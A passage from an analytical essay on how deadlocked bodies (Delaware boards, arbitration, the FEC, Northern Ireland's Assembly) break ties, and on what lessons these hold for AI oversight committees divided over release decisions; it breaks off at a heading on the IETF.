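2. Its response must have been reasonable and gone no further than the threat required. It must not have deprived stockholders of their vote or coerced them into voting a particular way.

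UIP's board passed the test. Many of the company's contracts allowed clients to leave if a custodian took over, which the trial court considered a threat to the company's existence. The board had long promised Bonnell shares and feared losing him, and Wout Coster himself had favoured making Bonnell an owner. The board could have given Schwat outright control by issuing him one more share, but it instead created three equal owners, any two of whom could outvote the third.

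Coster replied that the directors could have told the court how dangerous a custodian would be. Her objection was reasonable, since a judge could have refused the request or appointed someone with narrower powers, but the Supreme Court answered that the board didn't have to take that risk. The court also took a generous view of Coster's chances of winning a vote. She could win if Bonnell sided with her, and he had disagreed with Schwat on business matters, but he owed his shares to a board that Schwat sat on. The trial judge described the case as full of close calls, so the decision gives other boards little encouragement to issue shares to an ally.

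*Blasius* may be more useful than *Coster* to a body divided over AI risk. Members who expect a catastrophe if the other side wins have a sincere reason to add allies before the next vote, and so do members who think a halt would cause deaths. Delaware's courts don't accept such sincerity as a justification. However, their test protects stockholders' votes, and most committees and trusts have no stockholders, so a charter would have to include its own version of the test. For example, it could bar any change in the number of seats while a dispute over membership is open, and name an outsider to hear complaints.

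### Tie-breakers that members can agree on in advance

Elting and Shawe had no agreement about what to do if they fell out. Owners who plan ahead usually write one, and Delaware gives such agreements some weight. When stockholders directly manage a close corporation (a small company with few owners), one ground for appointing a custodian is that any remedy the owners had agreed on has failed, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

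A casting vote is the simplest remedy. The law firm Morris James describes a board of six that split three to three over a deal and over the chief executive's future. If the chair of such a board has a casting vote, the chair's side wins every dispute, so the two sides compete over who becomes chair. Rotating the chair each year shares the advantage, but it encourages each side to postpone difficult questions until its turn. The Speaker of Britain's House of Commons follows a better convention. In a tie, the Speaker votes to allow further debate where possible and otherwise to leave things as they are, so that no change passes without a real majority. An AI committee could copy this, provided its charter specifies whether leaving things as they are means the model is released or unreleased.

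An **independent tie-breaking director** gives the deciding vote to someone outside both camps. Two partners with two directors each might have those four choose a fifth, who votes only when the rest are tied. If they can't agree on a fifth, a court may help. Under the statute published by Counsel Stack, the Court of Chancery can appoint a provisional director to a deadlocked close corporation. On an AI committee, the tie-breaker would have the same power as the undecided member of the hypothetical committee of seven. Both blocs would examine every candidate's past statements about AI risk and might deadlock over the appointment. They are more likely to agree if they make the appointment before any model is in dispute, and for a fixed term that neither side can cut short.

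**Unequal votes for directors** are allowed under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which lets a charter give any director more or less than one vote, on all matters or only some. On a board split two against two, one side's senior director could have two votes on budgets and the other side's could have two on safety, so neither side would lose everything. The weakness, as at Ben & Jerry's, is the boundary between subjects, because a decision to cut the testing budget concerns both budgets and safety. Unequal votes are more dependable for covering a vacancy, such as the one that left Anthropic's trust without its majority.

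**Escalation to principals** sends a dispute up to the people who appointed the directors. If two companies' directors can't agree on the price of a jointly made engine, the two chief executives might have 30 days to settle it. They often can, because they can offer each other something else, such as a concession on a different contract. Members of an AI oversight body usually have no such principals, or have principals who are just as divided. Anthropic's employee vote sends one kind of dispute to a wider group, but those employees can only choose a side and can't trade concessions.

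In **mediation**, an outsider helps the parties look for a settlement but can't impose one. It helps most when they have misunderstood each other. For example, a mediator might discover that one bloc's demand for a "full review" means six weeks of testing, when the other bloc had expected a year. Elting and Shawe had no such misunderstanding, and several months of mediation achieved nothing. A committee loses little by trying mediation, as long as the charter sets a deadline and specifies whether the model stays unreleased in the meantime.

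In **expert determination**, the parties give a narrow technical question to a specialist whose answer binds them. Business partners who disagree about what a warehouse is worth might let a surveyor decide. An AI committee could use it to establish whether a training run passed a computing threshold or whether testers followed the agreed protocol. It couldn't ask an expert whether the model is safe enough, because that depends on both technical facts and how much risk is acceptable.

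### Arbitration and the final offer

An arbitrator hears both sides and imposes a decision. Suppose two blocs agree that outsiders should test a model before release but disagree on how long the tests should last. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any number of days. If arbitrators tend to choose the midpoint between the two requests, a bloc that asks for 120 days instead of 80 gains 20 days. Both sides therefore exaggerate, and neither wants to make concessions beforehand because the arbitrator might treat them as a new starting point.

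In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration to correct this. Each side submits one offer, and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it. Suppose the arbitrator thinks 60 days is about right, the permissive bloc offers 10 and the cautious bloc offers 90. The cautious bloc wins because 90 is closer to 60, but the permissive bloc would have won with an offer of 40. Each side therefore has a reason to look more reasonable than the other, and they might as well settle if both can predict the result.

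The offers should move closer together, but theory doesn't predict that they will meet. Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill worked out the best offers in 1983. Suppose both sides think the arbitrator's preferred number follows a bell curve centred on 60 days, with a standard deviation of 10. If each side cares only about the average result, the best offers are about 47.5 and 72.5 days. A side that concedes one more day from there loses half a day on average, because it wins half the time. The concession also raises its chance of winning by about two percentage points. With 25 days at stake, that gains it half a day, which cancels the loss. If the standard deviation doubles, so does the gap between the offers. Parties who dislike risk will move closer together.

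Evidence from labour disputes is less favourable than Stevens hoped. A 1984 study of New Jersey police pay disputes by Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom found that unions had won about two thirds of the final-offer cases. They saw no sign that arbitrators favoured unions. The likelier explanation was that the unions had made more moderate offers, which fits the theory. But in a 1992 laboratory experiment, Ashenfelter, Janet Currie and two co-authors found that bargainers failed to settle at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration, though making disputes more expensive did reduce them.

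Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for some players' salaries since 1974. The player and the club each name a figure, and if they don't settle, a panel chooses one of the two figures. Most cases settle. Baseball is unusually well suited to the method because the two sides argue about a single number, and both have detailed statistics and know what similar players earn, so they can predict fairly well what a panel will think. Even in baseball, many clubs now refuse to negotiate a one-year salary once the two sides have exchanged figures.

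Parties who have used an arbitrator once may also stop trying to agree, which labour economists call the narcotic effect. Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider reported in 1978 that police and firefighters in New York State who had gone through the state's procedures for stalled negotiations were more likely to use them again. This could mean that the procedures were habit-forming, or only that some employers and unions always get on badly. Richard Butler and Ronald Ehrenberg re-examined the data in 1981, allowing for such differences, and found the effect in the early years but the reverse later. The danger is therefore plausible but not well established.

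The main difficulty for an AI oversight body is finding a neutral arbitrator. In a pay dispute, both sides can accept someone with no prior opinion about what police officers should earn. An arbitrator of a dispute about AI risk needs a view of AI risk, or at least of who bears the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive, and the blocs disagree about both. If neither side can guess the arbitrator's view, the Brams and Merrill result implies that the two sides' offers will stay far apart, and the arbitrator will have to impose one of two extreme plans.

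Arbitration can still work on the terms of a release. Blocs that accept a release in principle could each submit a package covering the length of testing, the number of early users and the conditions for withdrawing the model. The charter should state the burden of proof so that the arbitrator doesn't have to invent one. Final offers are poorly suited to deciding whether to release the model at all, because there may be no middle ground for the blocs to move towards.

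### Buying out the other side

Under a buy-out or "shotgun" clause, one owner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Suppose two people each own half of a bakery, and one offers $100,000 for the other's half. The second owner can accept, or buy the first owner's half for $100,000. The first owner therefore has a reason to name a fair price, because the second can buy if it is too low or sell if it is too high.

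This works only if both owners can afford to buy and know what the business is worth. If the second owner can't raise more than $60,000, the first can offer $65,000 for a half worth $100,000 and be fairly sure of getting it. Bouchard asked Pincus to consider a version of the clause, known as a Texas shoot-out, for TransPerfect. The open auction gave Elting some protection because outside bidders could push up the price of her shares, even though the group she joined never made a competitive bid.

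A buyout can end a deadlock between a company's owners, but it would not work for an oversight body. A seat on such a body isn't property, and paying a member to give one up would be a bribe. The company's owners could lawfully buy each other out, but that would settle only who controls the company, and the richer side would usually win. The TransPerfect deadlock ended because one founder got the whole company. In an oversight body meant to contain both views, that outcome would be capture.

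A group that cannot agree can sometimes split up. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competing company in 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. The split let each group follow its own judgement, but it also meant two companies were building powerful models instead of one.

### Devices that slow a takeover

Companies also have rules meant to stop a sudden change of control. Delaware lets a company divide its directors into as many as three classes whose terms end in different years. If nine directors serve staggered three-year terms, a challenger who wins every contest gets three seats at the first election and needs a second election for a majority. Unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders can't remove directors on such a board early without cause. But staggering gives little protection to a narrow majority, because a five-to-four split reverses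 if the majority loses one seat.

Notice periods give the other side time to respond. Delaware companies must normally give stockholders between 10 and 60 days' notice of a meeting and, for a special meeting, state its purpose. Many bylaws also require challengers to name their candidates well in advance. Boards can abuse these rules. According to Seitz, one board required 70 days' notice of nominations but announced its meeting only 63 days ahead, so nobody could comply, and the court refused to enforce the rule. Stockholders can also avoid the notice period by signing a document instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. OpenAI's members could do this under its 2016 bylaws. An oversight body that wants a notice period has to prevent its members from bypassing it this way.

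Supermajority bylaws stop a bare majority from rewriting the rules, for example by requiring two thirds of the votes to add seats. Delaware's courts have allowed such bylaws where challengers still had a realistic chance of winning. Class votes let a group of stockholders elect its own directors. If a charter lets one class elect three of nine directors, only that class can remove those three without cause, however many votes the other stockholders have. The trust's control over its directors at Anthropic depends on this kind of right.

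All these devices also protect the people already in office. The best-known evidence is *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), in which the law professors Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000. They focused on "effective" staggered boards, which a bidder couldn't get around by adding seats or dismissing directors. No bidder won control of such a board through an election. The average target had a 61% chance of staying independent with an effective staggered board and 34% without one. These boards left the targets' stockholders about 8% to 10% worse off, because stockholders did worse when their company stayed independent and higher bids didn't make up the difference.

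Bebchuk and Alma Cohen added in 2005 that companies with staggered boards had lower market values. The boards may not have been the cause, since managers of weak companies may want more protection. Two court rulings in 2010 allowed a cleaner test. A Delaware trial court weakened staggered boards, and the state's Supreme Court reversed that ruling about six weeks later. Cohen and Charles Wang found that share prices moved as if investors thought staggered boards were harmful. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov replied that the result disappeared once they left out a few very small companies.

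Other researchers dispute how much harm staggered boards do, or even whether they do more harm than good. Thomas Bates and two colleagues found in 2008 that staggered boards made a takeover bid somewhat less likely, but that companies that received one were just as likely to be sold as those without staggered boards. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies over several decades and found no general loss of value when they adopted staggered boards. Robert Daines, Shelley Li and Charles Wang studied a 1990 Massachusetts law that imposed staggered boards on companies there. Values rose afterwards, mostly at innovative companies, perhaps because managers felt safer making long-term investments.

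The evidence that staggered boards keep challengers from winning control through elections is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make companies worse. The first finding also matters more to an oversight body, because share prices measure how well a board serves investors, which is little help in judging whether a safety committee makes good decisions.

Staggered terms, notice periods and supermajority rules carry over to AI oversight more easily than auctions or buy-outs do, because they don't require ownership. But their effect depends on how members are chosen. A staggered company board still faces an election every year, and a challenger can take control by winning two in a row. If the members of an AI panel choose their own successors, a challenger has no election to win, and staggering only spreads out the dates on which the majority can appoint more of its allies.

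## Public bodies divided between two camps: the US Federal Election Commission and the Northern Ireland Assembly

Lawmakers sometimes deliberately put two opposing camps into a public body. The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the law on money in federal elections, has six seats, and no party can hold more than three. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, the region's parliament, register as unionist (wanting to stay in the United Kingdom), nationalist (wanting to join the Republic of Ireland) or neither, and some decisions need votes from both unionists and nationalists. These rules have kept one side from taking over, but both bodies have spent long periods unable to act.

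### Six commissioners and four votes

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. At first the president, the House leaders and the Senate leaders each chose two commissioners, but in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't appoint them. Since then the president has nominated all six and the Senate has confirmed them, according to *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025). Commissioners serve a single six-year term but may stay on until a successor arrives, and two terms end every other year. Shana Broussard's term ended in April 2023, and she was still in office in December 2026.

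The Federal Election Commission needs four votes to investigate, sue, issue a regulation or give an advisory opinion (formal guidance on what the law allows), no matter how many seats are empty. When all six commissioners are present, any three who vote together can block a decision.

The members of Congress who designed the FEC were setting up a body to police their own campaigns. Senator Alan Cranston warned that it could become "a tool for harassment by future imperial Presidents". Others feared it would be too weak. CREW's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (2026), from a group that often files complaints with the FEC, quotes a senator who worried about a "toothless lapdog". The four-vote rule addresses Cranston's fear much better than the fear of weakness, because the FEC can't pursue anybody when its vote is tied.

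### What happens to a complaint on a 3–3 vote

Anyone can file a complaint with the FEC. Its lawyers invite the accused to reply and then recommend what to do. If four commissioners find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law, the FEC usually investigates. It needs four votes again to find "probable cause", and must then try to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, four commissioners can vote to authorise a lawsuit.

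The Federal Election Commission's *Memorandum in Support of Partial Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a case that stopped at the first vote. David Lewicki and Vladimir Shklovsky alleged that an unknown donor had secretly passed $5 million through three nonprofits to political committees before Georgia's 2020 Senate election. On 25 June 2024 the three Democratic commissioners voted to find reason to believe the law had been violated, and the three Republicans voted against. A motion to dismiss the complaint then also tied, with the Republicans in favor and the Democrats against.

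The FEC had therefore neither opened an investigation nor dismissed the complaint. Eight days later all six commissioners voted to close the file, which allowed the complainants to go to court. The Republicans published their reasons, arguing that the FEC needs credible evidence rather than speculation before it investigates.

Lewicki and Shklovsky sued, and in June 2026 the FEC's lawyers defended the dismissal. By then the three Republicans had left. The only remaining commissioners were Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, who had both voted to investigate, so the agency was defending a position that none of its current members had supported.

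### How courts treat a tie

When the FEC's commissioners tie on whether to pursue a case, the commission has no shared reasoning for a court to review. The federal appeals court in Washington solved this by treating the commissioners who voted against proceeding as the "controlling" group, whose reasons count as the FEC's. Three of the six commissioners can therefore block a case and also supply the reading of the law that courts examine.

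If a judge finds a dismissal contrary to law, the FEC has 30 days to comply with the ruling. If it doesn't, the complainant can sue the accused directly. But in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* (2021), the appeals court refused to review a dismissal that rested partly on prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom to choose which cases to pursue. Commissioners could apparently avoid review by mentioning discretion in their reasons.

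The full court declined to rehear the case in 2022. Judge Patricia Millett objected in a dissent, reproduced by the Election Law Blog, that a minority of commissioners could now make far-reaching legal rulings and shield them from the courts with a passing reference to discretion. Judge Neomi Rao replied in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* that Congress had given the minority its power by requiring four votes. She added that vacancies make the blocking group smaller. The FEC had only four commissioners when it considered this complaint, and two of them were enough to stop it.

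The law may still change. In January 2024 a panel of the same court again refused to review a dismissal based on discretion, but in October the full court cancelled that judgment and agreed to rehear the case, according to the Federal Election Commission's *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC*. More than sixteen months after the rehearing, the court had still not issued an opinion, according to Reason's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?*.

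Commissioners who want to investigate can respond to a deadlock by refusing to close the file. After the gun-safety group Giffords complained about spending by the National Rifle Association (NRA), the FEC deadlocked and three commissioners would not vote for dismissal. Giffords sued the FEC for failing to act and won the right to sue NRA affiliates itself. The NRA later tried to overturn that judgment, but the appeals court rejected its challenge in September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026).

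The NRA called this use of the rules a scheme. CREW replies that Congress wanted agreement between the parties for dismissals as well as investigations, so commissioners who won't dismiss are using the rules as intended. Secrecy is harder to defend, because a court that doesn't know about a tied vote may mistake disagreement for neglect. In *Heritage Action for America v. Federal Election Commission* (2023), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the FEC had acted unlawfully by not disclosing a 3–3 vote. An AI committee could avoid this dispute if its charter set a date on which a tied case closes and required both sides to publish their reasons.

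### How often the commission deadlocks

Estimates of the Federal Election Commission's deadlock rate vary widely because they count different things. *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, by Holman and Winchester for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted individual votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission* (2009) counted cases in the first year after new commissioners took office in 2008. *Supplemental Responses*, by the Republican commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor in reply to questions from Congress, counted cases that had ended after commissioners discussed them in closed meetings.

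| Source | Period | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holman and Winchester | 2003 | Enforcement votes that split | 0.9% (9 of 1,036) |
| Holman and Winchester | 2019 | Enforcement votes that split | 34.2% (132 of 386) |
| Congressional Research Service | 2008–09 | Enforcement cases with a deadlock | About 13% |
| Cooksey and colleagues | April 2019 to April 2023 | Cases with at least one split vote | 64% (289 of 451) |
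| Cooksey and colleagues | April 2019 to April 2023 | Cases with only split votes, apart from the vote to close | 14% (64 of 451) |

Deadlock at the FEC became more common. In Public Citizen's count, split votes stayed below 2% of enforcement votes until 2007 and were at least 10% in every year from 2008 to 2019. Some of this increase came from a sharp fall in the total number of enforcement votes, but there were also far more split votes.

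The next few years may have been calmer. The share of cases with at least one split vote fell from 85% in 2019 to 60% in 2022, and the share with only split votes fell from 24% to 13%. (These annual figures count a case again if commissioners discussed it in more than one year.)

Cooksey and colleagues argue that even these numbers exaggerate the problem. Commissioners often propose a motion they expect to lose so that their preference is on record, and then agree on something else. The figures also leave out 168 cases that commissioners settled by written vote without a meeting. Adding those cases lowers 64% to 46.7% and 14% to 10.3%.

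Their lowest figure is the best measure of deadlock as opposed to disagreement, because it excludes cases in which four commissioners eventually agreed on a matter of substance. But some cases are more important than others. Hunter (2019), a Republican commissioner, defended the FEC's record in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline C. Hunter* by pointing out that only the most complex and controversial cases reach a vote in a closed meeting. A body can settle hundreds of late-filing cases and still be unable to decide what the law means in its most important cases.

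### Failure to enforce, or protection from prosecution

Public Citizen sees the deadlocks as evidence that the FEC is failing at its main job. When three commissioners consistently reject a reading of the law, campaigns can predict that the FEC won't enforce it. They have little reason to comply, apart from the risk of a private lawsuit or a criminal case. Reformers have proposed five commissioners instead of six, so that ties would be rare.

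In the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*, Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, and David Keating defend the even split. They argue that with five commissioners, the president's party would control the agency that investigates its opponents. They say ties have typically made up less than 5% of substantive votes over the FEC's history, which is hard to reconcile with Public Citizen's figures for any year after 2007. They also argue that most ties come from honest disagreement about the law, and that Republicans have often voted to drop complaints against Democrats while Democrats voted to pursue them.

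That pattern is good evidence against simple favouritism. It also supports the critics, because the bloc with the narrower reading of the law gets its way without winning a majority. An AI committee could have the same problem without corruption or party loyalty. If release is the default, three members who sincerely hold a narrow view of what counts as dangerous can set the standard.

Smith and Keating accuse two reformers, Trevor Potter and Adav Noti, of hypocrisy. Potter and Noti had supported giving the FEC an odd number of commissioners, but after it lost its quorum under President Trump, they wrote that Congress should leave it unable to act. Their change of mind is another reason to set the rules before anyone knows who will benefit.

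### A commission with too few members

The FEC had six commissioners at the start of 2025. Sean Cooksey resigned on 20 January to work for Vice President Vance. Trump then dismissed Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic chair, who disputed his right to do so. Allen Dickerson left on 30 April, which brought the FEC below the four-member quorum it needs for major decisions. Trey Trainor resigned in October, leaving only the two Democrats. Garrett lists three earlier losses of quorum, in 2008, 2019–20 and 2020, the longest of which lasted about nine months.

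The FEC had been without a quorum for 19 months by 7 December 2026, when the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected the Senate to confirm both. The FEC had built up more than 300 unresolved enforcement cases, and about a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. It could still publish campaign accounts and point out errors in them, but it couldn't penalise anyone.

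When the FEC lacks a quorum, whoever is under investigation benefits, because the time limit for bringing a case keeps running. The lack of a quorum also leaves enforcement to the Justice Department, which can still bring criminal cases under campaign finance law. The department's leaders answer to the president, and unlike the FEC, it can act without the agreement of both parties.

Confirming both nominees would give the FEC two Republicans and two Democrats. Because it would still need four votes, each commissioner would have a veto, and a single resignation would stop its work again. Democrats won control of the next Senate in November and could refuse to confirm anyone once it sits. Former Republican commissioners warned before the vote that Democrats might do so "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). Democrats complained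 that Trump had nominated no Democrat (Office of Senator Padilla, *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*).

### What the president can now do

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected independent commissions. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld such protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

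The majority treated making binding rules and suing people in federal court as executive power that the president must control. The FEC does both, although neither case concerned it. The campaign finance act also has no clause limiting the dismissal of commissioners, so Weintraub's position was already weaker than that of the trade commissioner who lost.

If the ruling covers the FEC, the president can dismiss its commissioners at will, but replacements still need Senate confirmation and no more than three commissioners can belong to the same party. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could use quorum and supermajority rules to restrain presidents who can dismiss commissioners, although such rules would slow agencies down or stop them. The FEC already has both kinds of rule, which make it hard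 for a president to use the commission against opponents but easy to shut it down. When only four commissioners are in office, dismissing one leaves the FEC without a quorum.

Smith and Keating ask where Trump would find a fourth vote to punish Democrats. It could come from an independent. The law limits each party to three seats, but it doesn't reserve the other three for the other main party. Steven Walther, who served until 2022, called himself an independent, although a Democratic leader had recommended him and he often voted with the Democrats. A president with a friendly Senate could fill a seat with a loyal supporter who belongs to no party. Custom has discouraged this but may not prevent it, since custom no longer keeps presidents from dismissing commissioners.

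### Consent from both communities in Northern Ireland

Unionists governed Northern Ireland from 1921 to 1972. They were the majority, so nationalists had no prospect of power under simple majority rule. Three decades of violence killed more than 3,500 people before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 created an Assembly in which the two communities share power.

Most Assembly votes still need only a simple majority. Electing a Speaker, approving a budget or changing the Assembly's procedures requires "cross-community support", a form of concurrent majority. The Northern Ireland Act 1998 allows two ways to reach it:

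- **Parallel consent** is the support of more than half of the members voting, including more than half of the unionists and more than half of the nationalists voting.
- **A weighted majority** is the support of at least 60% of the members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and at least 40% of the nationalists voting.

In May 2022 voters elected 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 members who designated themselves as neither. If all 90 vote, a proposal needs the following support:

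| Route | All 90 members | 37 unionists | 35 nationalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel consent | 46 | 19 | 18 |
| Weighted majority | 54 | 15 | 14 |

Suppose every nationalist, every unaligned member and 15 unionists support a proposal. It has 68 votes, or 76%. It lacks parallel consent because only 15 unionists are in favour, but it passes by weighted majority. If one of the 15 changes sides, the proposal still has 67 votes, or 74%, but it fails because only 38% of unionists support it. Therefore 23 unionists, about a quarter of the Assembly, can block something everyone else wants, as can 22 nationalists. The 18 unaligned members can't, because the other 72 can outvote them under either rule.

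### The petition of concern

The largest source of vetoes was the petition of concern. If 30 members signed one, an ordinary vote then needed cross-community support. After the 2011 election, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) held 38 of the Assembly's 108 seats, so it could trigger this rule on its own.

Members lodged 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016, most of them from the DUP. Many concerned amendments to the same few bills, so the total overstates the number of separate disputes. Petitions often had little to do with protecting either community. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53–52 for same-sex marriage, and a DUP petition defeated the motion. The DUP had also used one in 2013 to protect one of its ministers from a critical motion. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, joined members of other parties in a petition that year to stop an amendment restricting where doctors could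 perform abortions. Nationalists used another in 2015 to block a welfare bill.

Parties used the petition whenever they expected to lose. This weakens the argument that, because any outside test would let somebody else overrule a community's fears, the community should judge for itself which decisions threaten it. A party has little reason not to use a veto if it doesn't have to give up anything or persuade anyone outside the party.

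In 2022 the UK Parliament tightened the rules for petitions of concern, following an agreement between the parties two years earlier. The 30 signatures must now come from at least two parties, and the signatories must give reasons. After 14 days, 30 members must confirm that they still want the petition. Members can't use a petition against a bill's first substantive vote, a motion with no legal effect or a finding about a member's conduct.

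Petitions had already become harder to organise after the 2017 election, when the Assembly shrank to 90 members but a petition still needed 30 signatures. The DUP won 28 seats, two too few to bring a petition alone. A threshold written as a fixed number becomes harder to reach when a body shrinks and easier when it grows, which matters for a committee that might expand.

### Two collapses

The Assembly's longest stoppages did not come from votes. The first minister and deputy first minister come from opposite communities and hold office jointly, so if either resigns, the other loses office too.

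In January 2017 the deputy first minister, Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin, resigned over a heating subsidy that had paid users more than their fuel cost. The parties took three years to agree on a new government. In February 2022 the DUP's first minister, Paul Givan, resigned in protest at post-Brexit checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. The DUP then refused to join a new government for two years. It also used its 25 of the Assembly's 37 unionist seats to block the election of a Speaker. If all 25 members voted against a candidate, at most 32% of unionists could vote in favor, below the 40% minimum. Without a Speaker, the Assembly couldn't hold any votes, including those that needed only a simple majority.

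Civil servants ran the government during both periods. In 2018 the region's Court of Appeal ruled that they couldn't approve a large waste incinerator without a minister, and the UK Parliament responded by giving officials wider powers. In 2019 Parliament also legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland from the following January. The DUP's veto had stopped the Assembly from doing so, but it couldn't stop Parliament, which had higher authority and lost patience while the Assembly wasn't sitting. If an AI committee deadlocks, managers or a government might similarly make its decisions for it.

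The United Kingdom and the European Union took another approach to the disputed trade rules, agreeing that the Assembly could keep them for four years by simple majority or for eight with cross-community support. In December 2024 members voted 48–36 to keep the rules. Unionists couldn't block the decision, but their opposition limited it to four years instead of eight. An AI committee could adapt this by letting a simple majority approve a model for six months and agreement between blocs approve it for two years. The shorter approval would do little if the developer published the model's weights, because nobody could recall them.

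### What concurrent majorities encourage

The American politician John C. Calhoun made the best-known early argument for concurrent majorities in *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851. He argued that if each major interest could veto decisions, leaders would have to compromise, much as jurors do when a verdict must be unanimous. Calhoun wanted the veto to protect the slaveholding South, which shows the idea's main moral weakness. A veto protects a minority whether or not its cause is just, and people outside the recognised groups (in his case, the enslaved) get no veto.

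The political scientist Arend Lijphart gave the idea its modern form in the 1960s and 1970s. He studied the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland, where deep religious or linguistic divisions had not destroyed democracy. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977) he described four features of "consociational democracy": leaders of all the main groups govern together, each group has a veto on vital matters, jobs and money go to groups in proportion to size, and each group runs its own affairs as far as possible. Northern Ireland's institutions have all four features to some degree.

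Donald Horowitz, another political scientist, argued that such systems reward leaders for defending their own side. A unionist politician who needs only unionist votes gains little by pleasing nationalists and can lose support to a more hardline unionist. Horowitz preferred voting systems that make candidates seek second preferences from the other community. Northern Ireland's 2003 election results seemed to support him, when the DUP and Sinn Féin overtook their more moderate rivals.

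Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary replied in 2009 that voters had chosen the strongest negotiator for their community without necessarily becoming more extreme. Both parties had also moderated their positions as they grew, and they governed together from 2007. This is a good answer to the claim that power-sharing always radicalises politics, but the later collapses suggest that a strong negotiator also has more reason to walk out. In 1975, Brian Barry had questioned whether Lijphart's cases proved that power-sharing had kept the peace, since Switzerland, for instance, might have been stable for other reasons.

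The voting formula can also give a camp's hardliners more power when moderates leave it. In the earlier example, 68 members supported a proposal, including 15 of the 37 unionists. If five of those 15 stopped calling themselves unionists before the vote but voted the same way, the proposal would still have 68 supporters. However, only 10 of the remaining 32 unionists, or 31%, would support it, so it would fail.

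An unaligned member's vote has less weight because it counts only in the overall total, while a unionist's or nationalist's vote also counts in the total for that designation. This mattered less when there were few unaligned members, but the unaligned Alliance Party won 17 seats in 2022, up from eight in 2017. Ending the designations would treat its voters equally, but unionists and nationalists would then need a different safeguard to replace their guaranteed veto.

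Members declare their own designation, and in 2001 some changed theirs to get a vote passed. David Trimble needed majorities of both unionists and nationalists to return as first minister. On 2 November, 29 unionists voted for him and 30 against. Three Alliance members then re-registered as unionists, and four days later he won the unionist vote by 31 to 29. This saved the government for a while, but the unionist majority depended on people who didn't consider themselves unionists. Since 2006, members have been able to change designation between elections only after changing or leaving their party.

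### Could seats or vetoes follow views of AI risk?

Suppose an AI committee of nine has four seats for cautious members, four for permissive members and one for an unaligned member. It adopts Northern Ireland's weighted majority, so a release needs six votes, including two from each camp. If two permissive people present themselves as cautious and win cautious seats, they and the four openly permissive members have the six votes needed to release a model without the support of any genuinely cautious member. Parallel consent would require three impostors. Cautious people could infiltrate the permissive seats in the same way to block releases.

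Pretending is easier here than at the FEC. Party leaders usually know the people they recommend and how they have behaved, but no organisation can vouch for everyone who worries about AI. A committee could check candidates' past writing, but that would favour people who had argued one position in public for years. Those people are unlikely to be faking, but they have the most to lose by changing their minds.

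Some members should change their minds. If good test results convince a cautious member, the committee has to decide whether that person still holds a cautious seat. Removing the member would punish them for learning. Keeping them would let the permissive camp gain the cautious side's consent by desirable means, such as persuasion, but also by offering a well-paid job afterwards, and outsiders can't always tell the difference. Northern Ireland's restriction on changing designation doesn't solve this problem, because it fixes members' labels but not their beliefs.

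A more practical arrangement would assign seats to nominating organisations. A consumer group and a scientific academy might choose some members, and an industry association others. Members would serve single fixed terms, and the organisations could not recall them. The rules would then depend on who appointed a member, which anyone can verify. Each organisation would have reason to screen out impostors to protect its own reputation. But someone has to choose the organisations, and that choice could decide the committee's balance for years. The organisations' views can also change, especially if one starts to depend on a developer's money.

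Guaranteed vetoes are also harder to justify on an AI oversight body than in Northern Ireland. Evidence can't show that a nationalist is mistaken about being one, and a community that might lose every vote for generations has a strong claim to protection. Views of AI risk are partly predictions, and some of them are wrong. Giving each view a permanent veto would protect the wrong one even after the evidence had become clear. The best argument for vetoes is that nobody yet knows which view is wrong, but that supports a veto with an expiry date, like a 30-day pause on a release, more than it supports permanent seats.

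A camp-based rule would also give less weight to members who fit neither camp, such as the majority on Axon's ethics board. Those members would have had to join a camp for their votes to count fully, and vote with people who had different concerns.

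## How standards bodies decide without unanimity

Standards bodies write the technical rules that let products from different makers work together. Their members often compete with one another, yet few of these bodies require unanimity, and some avoid counting votes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the rules computers follow to exchange data online, asks whether anyone has raised a serious objection that the group hasn't answered. Even one person can hold up a decision, but only until the group has dealt with that person's argument. The group's chair judges when it has.

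### Rough consensus at the IETF

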